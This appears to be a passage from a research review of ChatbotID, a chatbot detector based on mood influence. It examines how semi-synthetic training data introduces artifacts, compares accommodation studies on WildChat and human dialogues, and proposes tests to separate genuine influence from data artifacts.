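Unless the prompt repeated PersonaChat's limit of 15 words per message, an LLM would probably write more than the people it replaced, and a program could separate the classes by counting words. Yi and colleagues do not give the length of the LLM's replies. The results suggest that length did not clearly separate the classes, because neither ChatbotID nor RoBERTa-MPU scored much above 82% on PersonaChat. A smaller difference in length could still have contributed to those scores.

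Reply length would probably be a stronger cue on WildChat, because ChatGPT's replies there are so long. Suppose that half of the human-chatbot dialogues in the training data contain long replies, compared with 10% of the human-human ones. A detector that relies only on length is then 70% accurate on a balanced test set. If 90% of the WildChat conversations contain long replies, it scores 90% there and seems to do better on real data than on its training data. But if we add an equal number of human conversations, such as discussions between programmers, and 80% of them contain long replies, its accuracy drops to 55%.

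Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) dealt with the same problem in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*. They created training data for detectors of hallucinations, the false or nonsensical statements that LLMs sometimes produce. The acceptable answers came from existing conversation datasets, while an LLM wrote the hallucinated ones, so a detector could rely on differences in length or tone and ignore the content. To prevent this, they had another LLM summarise the style of the acceptable answers and added the summary to the first LLM's prompt as guidelines.

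Adding the guidelines reduced the distance between the two classes by 7% to 12%, where distance is the average of three measures of how similar two sets of text are. Some distance has to remain, because the hallucinated answers should differ in content. But the modest reduction suggests that a prompt alone does not make an LLM write like the people in a dataset.

Filtering can make LLM-written conversations differ from human ones even when the LLM's style is well controlled. CACTUS, a collection of LLM-written counselling conversations in Gong and colleagues' comparison, includes only those with 20 to 35 turns and a high average rating for counselling skill. About 86% of the candidates passed this filter. If the human conversations aren't filtered the same way, a detector can learn to label clumsy or unusually short conversations as human. This shortcut would fail on real chatbots, because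 nobody has removed their worst conversations.

Filtering can also make synthetic chatbots less like real ones. SimPsyDial, another collection in the comparison, excludes counsellor messages that are longer than 200 characters or contain line breaks or lists. These features are common in ChatGPT's answers, but a detector trained on SimPsyDial could not learn to associate them with chatbots.

ChatbotID's data avoid some of these problems. Each human-chatbot dialogue has as many rounds as its human original, so a detector cannot infer the label from the number of rounds. Yi and colleagues also don't mention filtering the LLM's replies for quality.

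### Marks of the source corpus

Conversations also carry marks of the collection they come from. Suh and Chang removed obvious ones, such as placeholders for redacted names, hid the chatbots' replies and trained a classifier to name the source of each conversation. It was right 53.3% of the time for seven collections, where guessing would give 14.3%. For three of them, WildChat and two other collections called LMSYS and ShareChat, they varied what the classifier could see:

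| Information available to the classifier | Accuracy (chance is 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| Number of turns and user words | 38.8% |
| First user message | 68.8% |
| All user messages | 72.5% |
| All user messages, with placeholders restored | 78.7% |
| All user messages and the chatbot's replies | 94.2% |

Most of the information is in the user's first message, before the chatbot has written anything. A classifier trained on only 400 conversations per collection reached 65.3%, so these traces are easy to learn.

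Matching the collections removes only some of these differences. For pairs of collections, Suh and Chang selected subsets with the same mix of purposes, topics, follow-up requests and lengths. A classifier was still 75% to 83% accurate on these subsets, where chance is 50%, which was only 3 to 6 percentage points lower than without matching. If someone adds human-human dialogues to WildChat for a balanced test, matching them on topic, length and purpose is worthwhile but will probably leave many other differences that a detector could use.

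In ChatbotID's training data, both classes share the user's half of each conversation, so only the partner's half can reveal the label through phrasing specific to the corpus. In the human-human version, the partner writes like the other people in MultiWOZ, with phrases such as "Do you like me to book it?" The LLM's replacement lacks these phrases, so a detector could learn to treat them as signs of a human and to answer "chatbot" when it finds none. This detector would score well on WildChat, because ChatGPT's replies lack the phrases too. But it might also label people who have never contributed to MultiWOZ as chatbots, because their messages don't contain the phrases either.

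Simulated users do not solve the problem, because they inherit traces of the conversations they learned from. An LLM trained on WildChat users therefore simulates those users rather than users in general. Suh and Chang gave pairs of simulated users the same goals and had them talk to the same chatbot. Classifiers trained on the resulting conversations could tell the two simulated users apart with 62.9% to 91.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers trained only on the original human conversations could still do so with 59.3% to 75.1% accuracy.

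### Replacing one side, completing a dialogue or writing both

The traces depend on how much of a conversation the LLM writes and how much of the rest it can see. In ChatbotID's procedure, the LLM sees only the earlier turns, as a chatbot would in a real conversation, but this produces some replies that don't fit the turns that follow.

Showing the LLM the later messages prevents many misfits and creates a different artifact. In the simple model of sentiment, $h'_t$ is the LLM's own contribution to the mood of its reply, $b$ is the original partner's influence on the user, and $e_{t+1}$ is random variation in the user's next mood. An LLM that sees only the past cannot anticipate that variation. If it sees the next message, it can adjust its reply to it, and the weight of the reply in the Granger regression becomes

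$$\gamma = \frac{b\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, h') + \mathrm{Cov}(e, h')}{\mathrm{Var}(h')}$$

The second term can make the LLM seem to influence the user even though the user's message came first. With this method, Yi and colleagues might have found influence in both directions in the same 200 dialogues.

The counselling comparison contains something similar with the roles reversed. In PsyDial, a collection of Chinese counselling conversations, GPT-4o rewrote all of the patient's messages while it could see the counsellor's entire side. Gong and colleagues measured how much the emotion in a counsellor's message reveals about the patient's next level of distress, beyond what the patient's current level and the stage of the conversation already reveal. The unit is the bit, and zero means that the message adds no information:

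| Collection | Who wrote the patient's messages | What the writer could see | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | People | The conversation so far | 0.0192 |
| PsyDial | GPT-4o | The counsellor's whole side | 0.0195 |
| CACTUS | GPT-4o, which also wrote the counsellor's | A plan for the session | 0.0094 |
| SimPsyDial | GPT-4, in conversation with a second GPT-4 | The conversation so far | 0.0040 |

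PsyDial's level of apparent influence almost exactly matches that of the human conversations, although no patient responded to its counsellors' messages as they now appear. Gong and colleagues attribute part of this apparent influence to how PsyDial was constructed. An LLM also edited the counsellors' messages afterwards to fit the new patient. The languages and the counsellors' roles differ between the collections, so the table does not isolate the effect of seeing later messages. But it shows that conversations can have a realistic level of apparent influence even when they were not produced by a realistic process.

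Better prompts did little to restore that process. Gong and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make the patient's emotional state respond to the counsellor's last message, and the measure rose only from 0.001 to 0.002 bits. With three newer LLMs, the same instruction closed less than 15% of the gap to ESConv. Prompts had more effect on the overall course of a conversation. GPT-4o's patients originally began to recover 26% of the way through. Instructions for a more gradual recovery moved this to 38%, closer to the 56% in ESConv. The patients in all these tests were LLMs, so the results are not evidence about how people respond to chatbots.

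Completing a dialogue is another way to avoid fixed turns. For one of SPADE's datasets, an LLM read the beginning of a human conversation and wrote only the next message, so there is no later human reply that could fail to fit. The best detector reached an F1 of 0.95 on these single messages, so the LLM's style was easy to recognise. The method is useful for studying style, but it can't show whether an LLM influences the other speaker, who never replies to it.

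When LLMs write both sides of a conversation, every message can respond to the one before it, but the supposed human is also an LLM. Zhou and Rui trained mostly on human-human and LLM-LLM conversations, with only about 300 between a person and an LLM. In the first two kinds, a detector can get the label as easily from the first speaker's style as from the second's, though in actual use the first speaker is a person.

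Zhou and Rui reduced this risk by randomly deleting some of the first speaker's messages during training, more often when an LLM had written them. On the GPT-4o test data, this raised accuracy from about 93% to 98%. They say the final figure, 98.14%, is for human-chatbot dialogues, but their description of the test data also mentions conversations between LLMs. If the test included those, the accuracy on conversations with a real human user could be lower.

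SPADE controls for a related shortcut, in which a detector labels a dialogue by whether it contains any LLM text. Its detectors are meant to identify customers played by an LLM. In some dialogues an LLM also wrote the booking system's side, and Li and colleagues paired these with dialogues between a human customer and an LLM system. Both classes then contain LLM text, so its presence no longer distinguishes them. ChatbotID has no equivalent control, because its human-human dialogues contain no LLM text.

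The traces differ in how they would affect a detector on real conversations between people and chatbots:

| Trace | Condition | Persistence in real conversations | Likely effect on a detector that relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of the generating LLM | An LLM wrote one class and people the other | Persists, especially with LLMs from the same developer | Succeeds without using influence |
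| Information from the researchers' prompt | The prompt contained a goal or a character | Mostly disappears | Misses chatbots |
| User messages that do not fit the replies | The LLM replaced one side without seeing later messages | Mostly disappears | Misses chatbots |
| Replies that anticipate later messages | The LLM saw the rest of the conversation | Disappears | Errs in either direction |
| Users who write as if to a person | The user's half came from human-human dialogues | Disappears if users know the partner is a chatbot, persists if they are deceived | Unpredictable, since both training classes share these messages |
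| Long or heavily formatted replies | Nobody matched the length and format of the classes | Persists and may become stronger | Succeeds on chatbots but flags people who write long answers |
| Absence of clumsy or very short conversations | Only the synthetic class had to pass a filter | Disappears | Misses chatbots |
| Absence of the corpus's typical phrasing | The LLM replaced a partner who wrote like the rest of the corpus | Persists | Succeeds on chatbots but flags people from outside the corpus |

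## Do people respond to chatbots in real conversations?

In their wording, they probably do. Whether they also do so in their mood, which is what ChatbotID relies on, is harder to establish.

One-way influence combines two claims. The asymmetry claim is that chatbots follow their users more than users follow chatbots. The no-influence claim is that users do not follow chatbots at all, so $b^*$, the weight of a chatbot's reply on the user's next message, is 0. Yi and colleagues' theory requires only the asymmetry claim, since they expected a chatbot to shape the user's feelings less than a person would. But their mean p-value of 0.45 from LLM to user is close to what the no-influence claim predicts.

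Asymmetry could arise because users follow a chatbot less than they would follow a person, or because the chatbot follows its user more than a person would. A detector could use either difference, but only the first would support the idea that people keep their moods to themselves when they talk to a machine.

### Who follows whom in WildChat

Research on accommodation, in which speakers adjust their style towards their conversation partner's, is mostly about wording, because words are easy to count. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured accommodation by both users and chatbots in WildChat. The English sample has 5,000 conversations of two to ten rounds, and the samples for seven other languages have between 2,482 and 5,000 conversations each.

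The measure is a convergence score, which compares how often a speaker uses a feature after the partner has just used it with how often the speaker uses it overall. Let $a = 1$ if speaker $A$'s message contains the feature and $b = 1$ if $B$'s answer contains it. The convergence of $B$ towards $A$ is

$$\mathrm{Conv}(B \to A) = P(b = 1 \mid a = 1) - P(b = 1)$$

Suppose 40 of 100 chatbot replies contain a negation such as "not" or "never". Users include a negation in 18 of the 40 messages that follow these replies and in 12 of the other 60. Their rate after a negation is 18/40, or 0.45, and their overall rate is 30/100, or 0.30. Their score is the difference, 0.15. A score of 0 means users are no more or less likely than usual to use a type of word after the chatbot uses it, and a negative score means they are less likely to.

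Blevins applied the score to nine classes of function words, the pronouns, articles, prepositions and other small words that people choose with little thought, and to the 100 most common nouns in each collection. For comparison, Blevins also scored human conversations from DailyDialog and from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical support chats. The English results were:

| Who follows whom | Function words, average | Negations only | Nouns |
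|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT follows its user | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| User follows ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| DailyDialog speakers follow each other | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| Ubuntu, person asking for help follows helper | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| Ubuntu, helper follows person asking | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.103 |

ChatGPT's score is about twice its users' for function words and three times theirs for nouns. Both averages are also higher for ChatGPT than for its users in all eight languages. Users' scores are close to those of DailyDialog's speakers and somewhat above those in the Ubuntu chats. On these figures, the asymmetry exists because ChatGPT follows its users unusually closely, not because users hold back. With negations, users followed ChatGPT more than people followed each other, since none of the three human-to-human scores differed significantly from zero.

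This appears to support the asymmetry claim and contradict the no-influence claim for wording, though factors other than accommodation can affect the scores. The data come from the same collection that Yi and colleagues used as evidence for their detector.

### Long replies and shared topics

Bhatt and Rios (2021), in *Detecting Bot-Generated Text by Characterizing Linguistic Accommodation in Human-Bot Interactions*, used the same measure and warned that it assumes messages of similar length. Rewriting the score shows why this matters:

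$$\mathrm{Conv}(B \to A) = \big(1 - P(a = 1)\big)\big(P(b = 1 \mid a = 1) - P(b = 1 \mid a = 0)\big)$$

The second factor is the difference that $A$'s choice makes to $B$, which in the example is 0.45 minus 0.20, or 0.25. The first factor, 0.6 in the example, reduces the score to 0.15. This factor gets smaller as $A$ uses the feature in more messages, and someone who writes long messages will use it in nearly all of them. If the chatbot wrote longer replies and 80 of them contained a negation, the score would be only 0.05, even if users reacted just as strongly.

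ChatGPT writes much longer messages than most of its users, so the measure probably understates how much users follow it. This strengthens the case that ChatGPT influences users. However, some of the gap between ChatGPT's score and its users' may only reflect the length of its replies, which weakens the case for asymmetry.

Shared topics can raise both scores without any accommodation. Suppose half of all conversations are about programming. In those conversations, ChatGPT uses the word "code" in 90% of its long replies and users use it in 30% of their short messages, regardless of what the other just wrote. Neither uses the word in other conversations. ChatGPT then uses "code" in 45% of all its replies but in 90% of those that follow a user's "code", so it scores 0.45. For users, the same rates are 15% and 30%, so they score 0.15.

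These scores are almost the same as the noun scores for English, 0.442 and 0.141, even though neither side follows the other in the example. The calculation assumes that the overall rates come from the whole sample, as Blevins's description suggests. If they came from each conversation separately, a topic that stays the same throughout would have no effect. One invented noun cannot explain the average for a hundred real ones, but the noun scores are still weak evidence about who follows whom. Function-word scores are more useful because function words depend less on the topic, although pronouns also vary with it, for example between a request for code and a request for a love letter.

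### Comparing users with other people's chatbots

Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, used a form of surrogate pair to account for chance similarity. They took 1,319 English WildChat conversations with GPT-4o, each at least five rounds long. For each user message, they measured how closely its mix of ten kinds of function word resembled that of the reply before it, and compared this with its resemblance to a random reply from another conversation. They did the same for GPT-4o's replies. The mix is measured in rates per word, so longer messages do not automatically have higher values.

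Users resembled their own chatbot's replies more than they resembled replies to strangers, by 0.037 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o resembled its own user by 0.068 more, or 1.8 times as much. This ratio is nearly the same as the one Blevins found for function words with a different measure, so the length of the replies is less likely to explain the whole asymmetry. Length may still matter somewhat, since the median user message has only 18 tokens and a message that short will lack most kinds of function word.

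The strangers' conversations were selected at random and usually had a different topic, so the comparison removes the similarity between any two English messages but not the extra similarity between messages on the same topic. Shared topic probably accounts for much of the effect. The users' figure was 0.055 in conversations about coding and 0.061 in creative writing, but only 0.018 in the large mixed group that matched none of the topic keywords. Chen and colleagues also attribute the high values to topic. However, the mixed group's figure was still significantly above zero, and that group contained the role-play and casual talk that most resemble the conversations in which ChatbotID is supposed to work.

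Chen and colleagues' human comparison gave a different result from Blevins's. In 500 telephone conversations from the Switchboard collection, people resembled their own partners less than they resembled strangers, by 0.031. Healey and colleagues found something similar for grammar in everyday talk. Partners on the telephone often take different roles, with one telling a story while the other says "uh-huh", which makes their wording less alike. Chen and colleagues caution against comparing the sizes of the effects, because speech differs from writing and the telephone turns averaged 18 tokens, compared with 324 for WildChat's user messages. Blevins's written baselines match chatbot conversations better, although the practice dialogues in DailyDialog may partly show how their writers imagined people respond to each other.

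### LLM replies in old conversations, and older chatbots

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) studied the chatbot's side of the conversation with a method much like the one used to create ChatbotID's training data. They gave 16 versions of the Llama and Gemma models at least the first five turns of a conversation from DailyDialog, film scripts or radio interviews. The model then took over one speaker's part while the other speaker's lines stayed fixed, so the researchers could compare its replies directly with the ones they replaced.

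The models' replies nearly always matched the previous message better than a random line from the same collection did, and often better than the original speaker's reply. Compared with the original speaker's replies, theirs were significantly closer in length to the previous message in 62.5% of the 48 combinations of model and collection, and reused significantly more of its words in 79.2%. But models trained further as chat assistants mostly matched the previous message less closely than models without that training, and some of the Gemma assistants matched it less closely than people did on several classes of function word.

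The results support one half of the asymmetry claim, that LLMs follow closely. They cannot test the other half, about how people respond to LLMs, because the human lines were fixed. Blevins and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for studies with live users.

Research on chatbots that predate the current generation of LLMs gives some evidence that people respond differently to machines. Bhatt and Rios found that, in conversations with these systems, people matched the bots' pronouns less than the bots matched theirs, but matched the bots' words about social life more. When they trained detectors on one set of conversations and tested them on another, a detector given only how the known human accommodated the possible bot reached an average macro-F1 of 0.58. One given only the possible bot's words reached 0.50, about the same as guessing.

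That is close to the idea behind ChatbotID, which is that the human's reaction reveals the bot. But Bhatt and Rios attribute the result partly to how badly the bots talked. One bot asked again about a user's hair colour, which they had already discussed, and responded to the answer with "I know the feeling". The user replied "What?", which doesn't echo any of the bot's wording. Some users also interrogated the bot instead of chatting with it. Blevins suggests that once a system is coherent enough, people accommodate it without thinking, much as they do with another person.

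If so, semi-synthetic dialogues may be more like conversations with these old bots than conversations with ChatGPT, because a fixed user turn, such as Mara's remark about the collision, can fit the reply before it just as badly.

### Do the two sides grow more alike?

Two further studies use other measures. In *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether two speakers' sentences become more similar in complexity. Their four measures include the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree and the distance between grammatically linked words. They divided each conversation into eight phases and checked whether the gap between the speakers narrowed more often than it did with the turns shuffled.

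In 7,850 English and 234 German conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chats with LLMs, narrowing was no more frequent on any measure. Narrowing was reported in four of five human collections, but in the two collections of everyday conversation it appeared on only one of four measures, and in one of those cases the p-value was 0.066. With four measures and a threshold of 0.1, unrelated data would pass on at least one measure about a third of the time if the tests were independent. The contrast with chatbots is clearest in a collection of 50 conversations in which one person explains a board game to another. All four measures showed narrowing there.

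When Wang and colleagues compared all four measures together, so that one speaker's tree depth could match the other's word distances, the result nearly reversed. Users and LLMs became significantly more alike in both languages, while people talking to each other did so in only one collection of human conversations. Neither analysis shows which speaker changed.

Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, compared 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT, from WildChat, with 10,784 conversations between people, from Topical-Chat. They scored each message for its similarity to the previous one in vocabulary, function words, polite phrases and sentiment, and averaged the four scores. Similarity fell steeply at the start of both kinds of conversation, then levelled off between people but kept falling between people and ChatGPT.

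The four studies therefore disagree about how conversations with chatbots develop:

| Study | What would count as growing closer | User | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blevins | Each message follows the last one more strongly than before | No consistent change | No consistent change |
| Chen and colleagues | Each side grows more like its own partner than like strangers' partners | Slight rise, only in pronouns | No change after the first reply |
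| Mitiaeva and Xiao | Neighbouring messages become more similar | Slight fall | Larger fall |
| Wang and colleagues | The gap in sentence complexity narrows | No narrowing on single measures | No narrowing on single measures |

Some of these results are compatible. If a user follows the chatbot to the same small extent in every round, Blevins's score stays flat even as the user's style slowly drifts towards the chatbot's. A user who matched the chatbot from the second message onwards would show no narrowing in Wang and colleagues' analysis, because the gap would already be closed.

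The rise that Chen and colleagues found for users may not be a response to the chatbot. Their figures imply that the extra similarity grows from about 0.02 at the user's second message to about 0.05 nine messages later. Only "I" and "you" words contribute to this growth, which occurs partly because people use "I" less as they go on. This brings them closer to GPT-4o, which rarely uses "I". But people on the telephone, who had no chatbot to imitate, also used "I" less over time, by a somewhat larger amount per turn.

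### Pasted text, early exits and old models

Users often paste text into a chatbot. In Chen and colleagues' sample, user messages had a median of 18 tokens but a mean of 324, because a few contained very long passages. If a user pastes ChatGPT's paragraph back and asks for a shorter version, the user will appear to follow ChatGPT on every measure of shared wording. If the user pastes a colleague's email instead, the measures will count the colleague's style as the user's. None of the four studies describes separating pasted text from what users wrote.

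Users can also leave when they dislike the answers. If people who get on well with a chatbot write more like it and stay longer, late messages would look more similar to the chatbot's even if no individual user had changed. Chen and colleagues checked for this and found almost no correlation (0.011) between a conversation's length and its average similarity. That is reassuring for the later turns, but their sample only includes conversations that reached five rounds. It leaves out conversations that users abandoned after two useless answers, and most WildChat conversations end even sooner.

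The models are also old. Blevins's sample contains conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the newest model Mitiaeva and Xiao name is GPT-4.1 Mini from 2025. Chen and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on 499 conversations with GPT-3.5 and found nearly the same extra similarity for users, 0.034. This suggests the result does not depend on one version of ChatGPT, though both models come from the same company. A newer model could write differently enough to change how people respond.

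### Why convergence and Granger prediction can disagree

A convergence score measures whether a user's message resembles the reply before it, while a Granger test also accounts for the user's own earlier messages. The results can differ, since a user may resemble the chatbot only because the chatbot copied the user.

Suppose a user writes about herself a great deal and the chatbot adopts her personal tone. Her next message is as personal as all her others, so it resembles the chatbot's reply. She has not followed anything. In the notation of the earlier model, the chatbot's reply is $A'_t = c'U_t + h'_t$ and the user's next message is

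$$U_{t+1} = aU_t + b^*A'_t + e_{t+1}$$

Suppose the user ignores the chatbot completely, so $b^* = 0$, and let $a = 0.6$, $c' = 0.8$, and the variances of $U$ and $A'$ both be 1. The correlation between the chatbot's reply and the message it answers is then 0.8, and the correlation between the user's next message and that reply is $ac' = 0.48$. A researcher who looked only at these correlations would conclude that each side follows the other, the chatbot more strongly. A Granger test with enough data would correctly find that the reply doesn't help predict the user's next message once the user's own history is taken into account.

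Comparing the user with strangers' chatbots does not remove this problem, because those chatbots have not copied her. The effect is likely to occur in practice too, since Blevins and colleagues found that in conversations between people, speakers' messages resemble their own earlier messages more than their partner's.

Neither Blevins nor Chen and colleagues controlled for the user's earlier messages as a Granger test does, so their results do not strictly refute the no-influence claim. They also leave open whether users follow chatbots as much as they follow people. ChatGPT copies its users more closely than a person would, which should raise the users' scores even if their real response is weaker, while its long replies should lower those scores. The nearly equal values of 0.035 and 0.036 are therefore weaker evidence of an equal response than they appear. Still, if users did not respond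 at all, these errors would have to produce a value close to the human one by coincidence.

A Granger test can also detect influence that a convergence score misses. If a user becomes more irritable each time the chatbot is cheerful, the chatbot's mood predicts the user's very well, but in the opposite direction. The convergence score would be negative, while the $F$ statistic ignores the direction of an effect. The claim of no influence therefore requires that users neither imitate a chatbot's tone nor react against it.

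Some evidence suggests that users react to chatbots in ways other than imitation. Mitiaeva and Xiao used features of one message to predict how similar the next would be to it, controlling for the previous level of similarity. More hedging and apology predicted greater similarity in the next message between people, but less when ChatGPT was the one hedging or apologising. This may be because ChatGPT often apologises for a mistake or when refusing a request, and the user then has to change the subject or complain. A Granger test would still count this pattern as influence.

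### Does a chatbot's mood affect the user's?

Findings about pronouns may not apply to sentiment, which ChatbotID used in its central comparison. People could pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without being affected by its cheerfulness, or calm down after a sympathetic reply without borrowing its words.

Mitiaeva and Xiao's sentiment measure comes closest to the claim about ChatGPT. They scored each message with VADER, a program that rates sentiment from a list of words, and calculated how far apart the scores of neighbouring messages were. As conversations went on, the sentiment of ChatGPT's replies became less similar to that of the messages it was answering. Users' sentiment also became less similar to ChatGPT's, but the trend was much weaker (effect sizes were −0.167 for ChatGPT and −0.067 for users). In conversations between people, they found no significant fall in similarity for the first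 speaker.

If anything, this goes against the idea that a chatbot tracks its user's mood more and more closely. But it gives no direct evidence about influence. A user may grow frustrated because ChatGPT answers every complaint with the same enthusiasm. Their moods then become less similar, even though ChatGPT caused the frustration. Two people who are content throughout a conversation have very similar moods, though they may have no effect on each other.

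VADER is also less reliable on long replies. It adds up the ratings of the words in a text and compresses the sum to a value between −1 and 1, so a long reply with many mildly positive words tends to score near 1 whatever its tone. In Mitiaeva and Xiao's data, the average ChatGPT reply was about 16 times as long as the average reply in the human conversations.

Even with a better measure, a chatbot that is nearly always pleasant would make influence hard to detect. Only the chatbot's own contribution, $h'_t$, counts in a Granger test, and the share of the remaining variation in the user's next mood that it explains is

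$$\frac{b^{*2}\,\mathrm{Var}(h')}{b^{*2}\,\mathrm{Var}(h') + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If $b^*$ is 0.5 and both variances are 1, the share is 20%. If the chatbot's tone is steadier and $\mathrm{Var}(h')$ is 0.1, the share is 2.4%, even though the user is just as sensitive as before. A Granger test on a short conversation would almost certainly miss an effect that small. So if researchers found the one-way pattern in real chats, users might still be responding normally to a chatbot whose tone hardly changes. The pattern would still be a real property of the conversations, and perhaps useful for a detector, but it would disappear if someone told the chatbot to vary its tone more.

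*An Empirical Analysis of Human-Bot Interaction on Reddit* (Ma and Lalor, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on whether people pick up a bot's tone, though it studied a single, much simpler bot that posted comments on Reddit. More positive comments from the bot tended to get more positive human replies, and people also reused some of the bot's words. This contradicts the no-influence claim for that bot, but a positive thread could have made both the bot's comments and the replies more positive.

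Bhatt and Rios's results on words for negative emotions are mixed. In one collection of chats with older bots, people followed the bot's use of these words more than the bot followed theirs, but in another the bot followed people's use more.

None of these studies assigned a chatbot's tone at random, so they can't separate the effect of tone from that of the topic or the user's own state. Chen and colleagues make the same point about wording and propose changing a model's style mid-conversation. WildChat users also can't stand in for fraud victims, because they know they are talking to a machine. The chatbot in the romance-baiting trial won more compliance than a human operator, and a chatbot that can do that may well affect its partner's mood too, even if ChatGPT's tone doesn't affect people who ask it to fix their code.

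## Which tests would tell the two explanations apart?

Seven tests would help, ranging from rerunning the finished detector on altered conversations to an experiment with live participants. Yi and colleagues report none of these proposed tests, though a few existing studies come close. Some would show what the detector relies on, and others would show whether a chatbot's mood affects its user. Both kinds are needed because the detector could fail to use that influence even if the one-way pattern is real.

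### Altering the test conversations

The easiest test needs only the trained detector and some human-human dialogues. A researcher swaps the partners of two dialogues, so that each person's messages alternate with replies written to someone else. The researcher then runs the detector again on these surrogate pairs, in which neither speaker can influence the other.

A detector that relies on influence should now label many of these dialogues "chatbot", because the partner no longer affects the user, while one that relies on writing style should give mostly the same labels as before, because people wrote every message. Shuffling the rounds alters the dialogues less. If each user message stays with its reply, shuffling preserves the style and most of the local coherence, but the reply no longer comes just before the message it influenced.

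Researchers could also delete the user's messages. A detector that relied only on influence would then fall to chance, because there would be none left to detect. Hager and colleagues found that GPTZero, the commercial detector, picked out the human in about 86% of pairs when given whole conversations, and in 89% when given only the messages of the person or machine being questioned. One side of a conversation can therefore be enough to identify an LLM.

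Altering a conversation also makes it less coherent, which weakens these tests. ChatbotID's semantic loss trained it to detect incoherent reasoning, so it might label a scrambled dialogue "chatbot" for that reason. If its labels stay the same, that is good evidence that it doesn't rely on influence, but if they change, the cause is unclear. Running the same test on a version trained without the Granger loss would help. If that version's labels change just as often, incoherence is the more likely cause.

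Testing ChatbotID on shuffled dialogues could also help explain why it does better on longer conversations. In SPADE, Li and colleagues found that ordinary text classifiers also detect chatbots more reliably as the number of user messages grows. If ChatbotID's accuracy rises as steeply with length on shuffled dialogues as on the original ones, the improvement probably comes from the extra text rather than from a pattern of influence that takes time to emerge.

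### Retraining with different targets

The published ablation measured the benefit of the Granger loss only on semi-synthetic data. The same ablation could be run on real conversations of both kinds without any new method. If the Granger loss helps there too, the detector learned something from it that carries over to real chats. If the benefit disappears, it came from something specific to the semi-synthetic corpus.

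Even a benefit on real data might not come from influence, because the Granger targets nearly duplicate the class label. Judging by the mean p-values for the 200 DailyDialog conversations, the partner's influence on the user was significant in at least 80% of the human-human dialogues and perhaps 5% to 15% of the others. This one test result would therefore match the label in more than 80% of dialogues.

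Two controls can separate the label from the influence. One replaces the Granger targets with copies of the label. The other keeps the Granger targets but shuffles them among dialogues of the same class, so that a human-human dialogue gets the results of some other human-human dialogue:

| Extra targets in training | Do they reveal the label? | Do they describe influence in this particular dialogue? |
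|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Copies of the label | Completely | No |
| Granger results shuffled within each class | As well as the originals | No |
| Original Granger results | Mostly | Yes |

The shuffled targets are a fairer control than a copy of the label. A copy mainly gives the classification loss more weight, and AdamW, the training algorithm Yi and colleagues used, largely cancels the effect of multiplying the whole loss by a constant. A copy might therefore add little, which would make the original targets look better than they are. The shuffled targets are as numerous and noisy as the originals, so if the originals still do better on real data, the content of the Granger tests must matter.

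This comparison needs many training runs. In the published ablation, accuracy on PersonaChat with the classification and Granger losses had a standard deviation of 8.55 percentage points, not much less than the 10.8 points that the Granger loss added. A result from one LLM also might not hold for another. When Yi and colleagues applied their whole method to four LLMs, the gain ranged from 6 points for Gemma on DailyDialog to 28 for Qwen-2 on MultiWOZ.

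### Measuring influence in real chats

To test how people react to chatbots, which none of this retraining shows, researchers can run the Granger test on long conversations from WildChat or a similar collection and on human-human conversations of similar length and topic. For instance, they could compare programming questions to ChatGPT with technical support chats between people. The regression for the chatbot's reply should include the user's latest message, which the published equations leave out.

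If chatbots have no influence on their users' moods, about 5% of the tests from chatbot to user will be significant by chance, and the tests between people should be significant clearly more often. If the one-way pattern was an artifact of how the data were constructed, and people respond to chatbots as they do to each other, the two rates should be similar.

The number of conversations needed depends on the difference the researchers want to detect. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true rates of significant results in the two groups, and $\bar{p}$ their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

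$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

dialogues. For rates of 5% and 15%, the numerator is about 1.40 and the denominator is 0.01, so $n$ is about 140. WildChat has enough long conversations, so the harder part is finding suitable human ones for comparison.

Even a rate of 15% implies considerable influence if the conversations are short. By a rough calculation that assumes a lag of 1 and equal variation in both speakers' moods, the weight $b^*$ of the partner's reply on the user's next message would have to be about 0.4 to produce that rate in ten-round dialogues, or 0.23 in twenty-round ones. A weight of 0.5 would be significant in only about a fifth of ten-round dialogues and half of twenty-round ones.

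A single regression across all dialogues uses the data better. Each dialogue gets its own average mood, but all dialogues of one type share one $b^*$. With 140 ten-round dialogues per group, the regression could detect a difference in $b^*$ of about 0.12, less than a third of the smallest difference the comparison of rates could detect. It also helps with chatbots whose tone hardly varies, because a steady tone makes the pooled estimate of $b^*$ less precise but should not shrink it.

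Pooling has its own problems. Estimates from very short series are biased, though the bias should be similar in both groups if the series have matching lengths. If some users imitate a cheerful chatbot and others find it irritating, the two effects can cancel out in the average. Researchers should therefore report both the pooled weight and the share of individually significant dialogues.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* comes closest to this test. It uses real chat logs to examine influence in both directions, but it concerns false beliefs rather than ordinary moods. People who had delusional episodes may also have been unusually open to a chatbot's influence.

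### Newer collections of real chats

WildChat's conversations are mostly short, and many come from models that are now old. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations from links that users chose to make public. They cover ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, from April 2023 to October 2025. They average 4.62 turns, compared with 1.61 in the 3.2 million WildChat conversations that Yan and colleagues count. The median is only 2, so the longer half must average at least seven turns. That leaves many conversations long enough for a Granger test with a short lag.

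The ChatGPT and Grok conversations also have a timestamp for each turn. If a reply affects the user's mood, the effect should be stronger when the user answers within a minute than when they return the next day. Researchers could check WildChat users' apparent reactions for this pattern, but the result wouldn't be conclusive, because people may also change the subject after a long break.
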